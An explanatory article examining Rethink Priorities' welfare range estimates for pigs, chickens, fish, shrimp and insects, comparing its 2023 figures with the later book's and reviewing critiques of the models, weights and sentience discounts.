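The discount for sentience starts from estimates that three Rethink Priorities researchers published in 2019. Duffy updates them by comparing an animal's traits with the abilities that humans sometimes exercise unconsciously. If people can do something without awareness, an animal's ability to do it is weak evidence of sentience. Duffy divides the animal's score by the score for unconscious human processes, raises the result to the power of one quarter, and multiplies the initial probability by that number. If the animal's score is twice as high, its probability of sentience is multiplied by only about 1.19. Duffy calls this exponent somewhat arbitrary.

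The initial probability of sentience matters a great deal for fish. The 2019 estimates didn't cover carp or salmon, so the team gave them the probabilities for crabs. Largely for that reason, carp ended up with an average probability of sentience of 0.45, compared with 0.88 for chickens. Dividing each animal's 2023 mean welfare range by its probability of sentience gives a rough estimate of its range if it is sentient: about 0.39 for carp and 0.37 for chickens. So nearly the whole gap between the two species comes from the sentience discount.

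Salmon have the same problem, which helps explain why bees ranked slightly above them in 2023. Rethink Priorities finds that ranking implausible but did not change it, partly because it had no principled way to do so.

### The estimates in 2023 and in the book

Vasco Grilo, a critic of the project who wrote *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025), listed the book's mean estimates in a comment and compared them with the 2023 figures. The book's estimate was 8.71 times the 2023 figure for shrimp and 5.62 times the 2023 figure for black soldier flies. But the 2023 figures he used are medians, so the table adds the 2023 means from Duffy, and its last column compares the book's means with those.

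| Animal | 2023 median | 2023 90% interval | 2023 mean | Book's mean | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 | -9% |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 | +23% |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.349 | 0.27 | -23% |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.175 | 0.24 | +37% |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.190 | 0.27 | +42% |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.044 | 0.073 | +66% |

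The mean for shrimp rose by 42%, far less than Grilo's figure suggests. The book's mean for octopuses is 27% above the old median but 23% below the old mean, so even the direction of the change depends on which old figure it is compared with.

The medians may still have changed a lot. Grilo adds that the book's means and medians are close. If so, the median for shrimp must have risen severalfold, because in 2023 a minority of very high results raised the mean to about six times the median. A funder who wants to do the most expected good should use the mean, which gives those high results their due weight. But the 2023 post presented medians, so a funder who relied on it would have given shrimp about a ninth of the weight that the book's mean supports.

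Another reader guessed that the book assigns shrimp and flies a higher probability of sentience. That would raise their means, but it can't be the only change. Chickens already had a 0.88 probability of sentience in 2023, so raising it to 1 would have increased their mean only to about 0.37, below the book's 0.40. The lower mean for octopuses and the smaller gaps between means and medians suggest that the models or their weights also changed, making extremely high results rarer.

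Fischer wrote under Grilo's post that the team now stands behind "really just what we published in the book". He added that the team is sceptical of the precise numbers and has long encouraged people to focus on orders of magnitude. At that level of precision, the revision is unimportant for pigs and chickens, but for shrimp the order of magnitude depends on whether a funder starts from the old median of 0.03 or the book's mean of 0.27.

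### What the intervals leave out

The 2023 intervals are wide, and much of their width comes from disagreement between the models. Uncertainty about individual traits contributes less, because the simulation decides separately whether an animal has each trait, so the errors tend to cancel out. If an animal had a 50% chance of having each of 90 equally important traits, the simulation would give it between about 41% and 59% of them in nine runs out of ten. The intervals don't allow for errors that affect many traits at once, such as reviewers being too generous to animals, and these wouldn't cancel out.

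The lower ends of the intervals mostly reflect the neuron-count model. It has a weight of one ninth and gives by far the lowest results, so it determines the lowest 5%. Without it, the interval for pigs would start at 0.199 instead of 0.005, so someone who rejects neuron counts has no reason to take the lower figure seriously.

In each run, Duffy multiplies the welfare range by the probability of sentience. The intervals therefore include uncertainty about that probability, but not the zero welfare range an animal would have if it weren't sentient. If Duffy instead set the range to zero in the runs where the animal isn't sentient, more than half of the runs for carp, which have a 0.45 probability of sentience, would give zero. The median would then be zero too, but the mean would stay the same, which is another reason for funders to prefer the mean.

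Missing data don't widen the intervals, because unknown traits count as absent in every run. The intervals also don't reflect doubts about counting some traits five times as much as others. Duffy says that they express the team's uncertainty given its method and leave out any doubts about the method itself.

They can also make the ranking of two species look less certain than it is. The intervals for pigs and chickens overlap heavily, but if one model is correct, it is presumably correct for both species, so their true ranges would tend to be high or low together. We could then be much more certain which range is larger than the overlap suggests. When a reader raised this, Fischer replied that the team had discussed linking the estimates this way but worried about trusting the models too much.

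In 2023, Rethink Priorities also gave probabilities for some broader claims, assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient. It gave a probability of 0.7 that the welfare ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are within a factor of two of one another, and 0.65 that the ranges of these animals and humans are within a factor of ten of one another. It gave 0.6 that the ranges of the invertebrates it studied are within a factor of 100 of those of these vertebrates.

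## How have philosophers and other readers responded?

No philosophy or animal welfare journal seems to have reviewed the book yet. Most of the detailed criticism comes from online discussions, where Fischer has often replied. The publisher's endorsements supply most of the praise. Peter Singer, the author of *Animal Liberation*, writes that in fifty years he has never seen a project so "philosophically and empirically daring". The philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek warns that the book may not be a comfortable read, but values it for shaking human prejudice and pride. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck says the book argues persuasively that many more animals matter, and matter more, than many people thought.

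Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and Clatterbuck has worked with Fischer, the book's editor. They wrote "Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience" together for the journal *Ethics* in 2025, according to Texas State University's list of his publications. Her summary also goes further than the estimates, because getting from a welfare range to how much an animal matters requires a moral premise such as unitarianism.

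Fischer says more cautiously that many farmed animals can probably feel pains "that aren't that much less intense" than those humans can feel. Some objections challenge this claim, and others only the book's numerical estimates.

### Too friendly to animals?

In *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, published shortly before the book, Nick Laing picked out four decisions that he thought had raised the project's estimates, some by a factor of ten or more. He doesn't argue that any of the four was wrong. One decision was to give neuron counts little weight. Another was to treat a behaviour as equally good evidence in any species, whereas Laing expects a frightened human to feel more than a pig, chicken or shrimp that behaves the same way. He also suspects that people who work on animal welfare lean towards high estimates because these help them argue for animals.

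Fischer replied that the question is whether a decision was mistaken, not whether it favours animals. A critic of the main claim would need some reason to think that another team would find much weaker pain in chickens, that neuron counts track intensity, or that there is a principled way to discount behaviour. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't fully answer Laing's worry, because when nobody can check judgement calls against the truth, a series of them that all favour the same side is some evidence of bias.

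Vasco Grilo calculated how Laing's discounts would affect a funder's choice. Using a middle value for the combined discount, he cut the welfare ranges to about 0.26% of the project's figures. By his estimates, corporate campaigns for chickens would still do 3.9 times as much good per dollar as the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates charities that mostly help people in poor countries. A programme for the humane slaughter of shrimp would do 112 times as much good per dollar as those charities. But a 3.9-fold difference is well within the error of such estimates, so under Laing's discounts the chicken campaigns and GiveWell's top charities would do roughly equal good per dollar.

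### Counting traits

Critics also object to the coarse grades, which class both shrimp and bonobos as social although bonobos have far more complex social lives. Michael, a commenter on Laing's post, partly defended the grades. He thinks that more varied and flexible reactions to fear mostly reflect intelligence, and he wouldn't say that young children suffer less because their reactions are less flexible. He would look instead at panic-like behaviour, which he considers the best evidence that an animal can feel disabling pain. The project's reviewers found this behaviour in pigs and chickens but marked it unknown in shrimp.

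Michael's defence works for fear but creates a problem for the rest of the list. If a richer social life doesn't make feelings more intense, it's hard to see why having a social life at all should count as evidence of intensity. The shrimp's missing grade is also a problem, because in 2023 it meant they got no credit for what may be the most relevant trait.

The results also depend on which traits are on the list. Suppose an animal has 25 of 50 traits, which gives it a score of 0.5. If researchers add 450 narrow mental abilities and the animal has 45 of them, its score falls to 0.14, although nobody has learned anything new about its pain. Adding the traits up is also a choice. If traits multiply each other's effects, an animal with half of them could have much less than half the human range. When a reader raised these points, the team agreed with all of them and said it had flagged several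 from the start. This reply is candid, but it doesn't give a funder a reason to prefer one list to another.

### Three models and their weights

The book combines three models, down from nine in the 2023 calculation. Grilo found only one line in the book on how much each counts: 60% for a simple additive model, 30% for a neurophysiological model and 10% for the equality model. The team had left the equality model out in 2023. The new mix of models helps explain why extremely high results became rarer. It leaves out the undiluted experience model, which could place an animal above a human.

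Grilo thinks such weights are close to arbitrary. He imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If 60% correctly choose the 2nd and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average exponent is about 45, which is absurd. Averaging over weights is only worthwhile if the people who chose them know something about the answer.

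The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the models mostly give results between zero and one, and no single model can change the average very much. Suppose the neurophysiological model gives chickens a value near zero, as the neuron-count model did in 2023, and chickens keep their 0.88 probability of sentience. Swapping the weights of the neurophysiological and additive models would then lower the chicken's estimate from 0.40 to about 0.25. Neuron counts would need about 91% of the weight to cut the 2023 figure for chickens tenfold. Fischer has put the trait data, neuron data and code online, so readers can try other weights.

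It's less clear what should replace the team's judgement. Under Laing's post, one commenter argued that someone with no information would start by giving all individuals equal weight. Another, Jeff, replied that such a person might as well start by giving equal weight to cells, atoms or neurons, which would heavily favour humans.

The estimates are stable partly because the team takes an ordinary average. Grilo prefers to multiply an animal's 2023 estimate by its neuron count as a fraction of a human's and take the square root, which gives 0.029 for chickens and 0.00017 for shrimp. This isn't a better way to handle uncertainty, because someone who gave equal credence to the two chicken figures, 0.33 and 0.0026, would expect about 0.17. Grilo's formula makes sense only as a separate theory that having few neurons weakens the feelings an animal's behaviour suggests, and there is no evidence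 that this effect follows a square root.

### More levels or stronger feelings?

*The acuity problem*, an essay from 2026, questions whether the traits are evidence of intensity at all. It builds on Shevlin's distinction between expansion and compression, under which an animal that can tell apart more levels of feeling, and so has greater acuity, need not have a wider range of intensity. According to the book's sixth chapter, intensity should increase with the complexity of the choices an animal faces. *The acuity problem* argues that complex choices call for more levels of feeling, but not necessarily more extreme ones.

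For example, suppose an ant has only two levels of bad feeling, one for mild hunger and a worse one for starvation. If its fear of drowning is on the same level as mild hunger, it may well risk its life to reach a leaf floating in a puddle. Evolution could fix this by adding a level between the two for the fear of drowning. It could also add a third, worse level for starvation and use the second for the fear of drowning. Either change would help the ant choose, but only the new worst level would widen the range of how bad it can feel.

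The book's fifth chapter acknowledges "no particular reason" to think that a trait expands an animal's welfare range rather than compressing it, but the additive model always counts the trait as evidence of a wider range.

There could still be a link between acuity and range. Two simple animals, Dolores and Mildred, might both do whatever it takes to avoid starving, even though Dolores feels far worse pain. Perhaps natural selection favours Mildred, because extreme pain distracts an animal from its other needs or takes more energy to produce. If so, very intense pain would be more likely in animals that need many levels of pain. The essay argues that starvation ought to override other needs, and that nobody knows whether worse feelings use more energy. It also rejects the compromise of assuming that evolution added levels at the top of the range half the time, because not knowing how likely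 something is differs from thinking it 50% likely.

The essay goes too far in suggesting that all the usual evidence may concern acuity. Panic-like behaviour is evidence that a feeling can take over an animal's choices, which has little to do with how many levels of feeling the animal distinguishes. But Dolores and Mildred would behave the same way, so we can't tell even from panic how bad the feeling is in absolute terms.

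### Browning's otters

Heather Browning had described this general difficulty before the book came out. She imagines giving crayfish to Paddy and Sneezy, two otters she used to work with. Paddy's response scores 200 on a combined measure of behaviour and physiology, and Sneezy's scores 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish twice as much, or she may just be more excitable. The measurements fit both explanations, and more measurements of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

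We can compare the otters' enjoyment only by making an assumption. If we assume they have the same capacity for welfare, we can compare each score with that otter's own range. Paddy's responses run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180, so both scores are about 55% of the way up and the otters enjoy the crayfish equally. If we instead assume that the same score means the same feeling in both otters, Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much. Browning thinks that shared anatomy and evolutionary history can justify one of these assumptions for close relatives, but rarely for animals as different as lions and lungfish.

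The book avoids the simplest form of the problem because it doesn't compare how strongly animals react. But Browning argues that using brain size or mental complexity as a proxy also relies on the second assumption, since it requires the proxy to have the same relation to feeling in every species. The additive model depends on this being true of every trait on its list. For instance, anxiety-like behaviour has to add as much to a carp's welfare range as to a pig's.

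Browning allows that agreement between several indicators can help if they work through independent mechanisms. The traits on the book's long list may not meet this condition, because a single improvement in an animal's ability to learn could give it several of them at once. All of them might also be evidence of acuity instead of range. Browning's argument therefore still applies to the book. It also applies to Višak's claim that all ranges are equal, which extends the first assumption to every species.

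Browning's fallback options aren't much use to a funder either. People could agree on weights by convention, or accept only changes that leave nobody worse off, but the second rule gives no way to choose between helping the lion and the lungfish. Browning adds that a comparison only has to be reliable enough for the decision at hand. The book's broad claim about farmed vertebrates has a fair chance of meeting that standard, because these animals share much of the relevant anatomy with humans. Its figures for shrimp and flies have a much weaker basis.

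### Nematodes and bacteria

Grilo tested the method by applying it to much simpler organisms. Rethink Priorities had calculated results for nematodes (tiny worms), plants and microbes under two of its nine 2023 models. He averaged these with zeros for the other seven models and multiplied by the probability of sentience, which Rethink Priorities puts at 6.8% for nematodes. This gave each nematode at least 0.0033 of a human's welfare range. There are about 10²¹ nematodes, so their combined welfare range would be some 400 million times that of all humans. For bacteria, which he guessed have a 0.46% probability of sentience, the multiple is nearly five quadrillion.

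Grilo doesn't believe these ranges and takes them as a reason to distrust the method. Much of the problem comes from the grades, because even a "likely no" is worth 12.5% on average. The pleasure-and-pain-centric model has 37 equally weighted traits, so an organism graded "likely no" on all of them would still score 0.125. With 22 such grades and 15 unknowns, it would score 0.074, which is the figure for bacteria. The book's weights add to the problem. If its equality model, which has a weight of 10%, covered nematodes, that model alone would give them 0.0068, about twice Grilo's lower bound.

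Fischer answered that the team never meant its models for organisms whose sentience is extremely improbable. He said they were built to help with questions such as whether hens matter so much more than carp that they should come first even if carp are more numerous, or whether a funder can ignore insects entirely. He admits that he has no precise cutoff for "extremely improbable" and says finding one would be a separate research project. Duffy explained that Fischer thought of adult insects as the limit and included silkworms, which are larvae, only to see what the models would imply.

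Grilo asked why black soldier flies fall inside the limit and nematodes outside it. Nematodes can learn by association, and they have cells that detect harmful stimuli. Morphine delays their response to heat, and when hungry enough, they will cross something noxious to reach food. He thinks they may have well over a 10% chance of being sentient.

The limit is defensible, but improbable sentience is an odd reason for it, because a sentience discount that worked properly would make it unnecessary to exclude any organism. A better reason is that the errors are no longer small relative to the result. A score based largely on "likely no" grades contains little information, and multiplying it by a population of 10²¹ makes any error in it enormous. This gives Fischer a principled reason to leave out nematodes and bacteria, but not a sharp boundary. It also weakens the estimates for flies and shrimp,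 though less.

### A formula that nearly matches the book

Grilo also found that a simple formula comes close to the book's results. The formula divides an animal's neuron count by a human's and raises the result to the power 0.188. It accounts for 78.6% of the variation in the book's welfare ranges. The table applies the formula to six of the animals, using the neuron counts Grilo took from Rethink Priorities.

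| Animal | Neurons as share of human | Formula | Book's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 0.58% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Pigs | 0.50% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.26% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0.015% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.0004% | 0.10 | 0.073 |
| Shrimp | 0.00009% | 0.07 | 0.27 |

With an exponent this small, a tenfold drop in neurons lowers the range by only about 35%. The book's results therefore loosely follow neuron counts, but they differ much less between species than the neuron counts do.

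The fit doesn't show that neurons make feelings more intense. If the neurophysiological model is proportional to neuron count, it adds less than 0.002 to any of these six estimates, so the pattern must come mostly from other sources. Animals with more neurons tend to have more of the mental abilities that the additive model counts. Scientists have also studied vertebrates more than invertebrates, which gives them more chances to find these abilities in vertebrates. The formula is also a poor guide to smaller animals. The book's figure for shrimp, which have the fewest neurons of the six, is nearly four times what the formula predicts.

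Grilo nevertheless uses the formula, with the exponent rounded to 0.19, to support his argument about scope. This time he assumes that every animal with fewer neurons than those in the book has no welfare at all. Soil ants and termites still count, because they have about 2.9 and 1.2 times as many neurons as shrimp. By his estimate, cage-free campaigns would harm these insects about 20 times as much as they would help hens. Fischer's limit doesn't obviously rule this out, since ants are adult insects, like the flies in the book. Grilo's ecological assumptions are weaker, both about how a campaign for hens changes the number of ants in the soil and about whether an ant's life is good or bad on the whole.

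### Who uses the estimates?

Fischer said that the project's biggest impact has perhaps been on animal welfare economics. Once economists can convert a year of animal welfare into human terms, they can put a monetary value on it and compare it with a policy's other costs and benefits. *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews ways to include the animals' own perspective in economic evaluations of policy. The article shows that agricultural economists take the problem seriously, but not that they have adopted the book's numbers.

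Economists also need to know how much a policy improves an animal's life. As Fischer points out in *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025), the standard tools for assessing animal welfare rank conditions without measuring the distance between them. One widely used system grades problems from A (none) to E (very severe) but doesn't specify how much worse an E is than a D.

Charities and donors have mostly seen the 2023 figures. Faunalytics' *How Much Do Animals Feel*, a summary for animal advocates, reports that a chicken in extreme conditions might suffer about a third as much as a human and puts salmon at 5% to 10%. Both match the 2023 medians. Rethink Priorities also offers donors a tool called the Donor Compass. After Grilo asked for more low weights for animals, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, Marcus Davis, agreed that they could be valuable and suggested that people with detailed views use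 the tool's advanced mode.

Open Philanthropy did not simply adopt the 2023 figures. A reader inferred that its own moral weights were one or two orders of magnitude lower, but it replied that a gap of two orders of magnitude came from three parameters together, not moral weights alone. It declined to publish precise numbers because it was too uncertain about them.

The choice of edition matters most for insects. Grilo has urged analysts to stop using the 2023 figure for silkworms, 0.002, when they model the benefits of helping farmed insects and crustaceans. The book estimates 0.073 for adult black soldier flies but has no estimate for larvae, the stage at which farms usually kill them. *The acuity problem* reports that Clatterbuck's 2025 assumptions about cost-effectiveness favour insects over chickens if a chicken's range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's. If that threshold applies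 to estimates already discounted for sentience, chickens come first under the 2023 medians, which put a chicken's range at 26 times a black soldier fly's, but insects come first under the book's means, which put it at 5.5 times.
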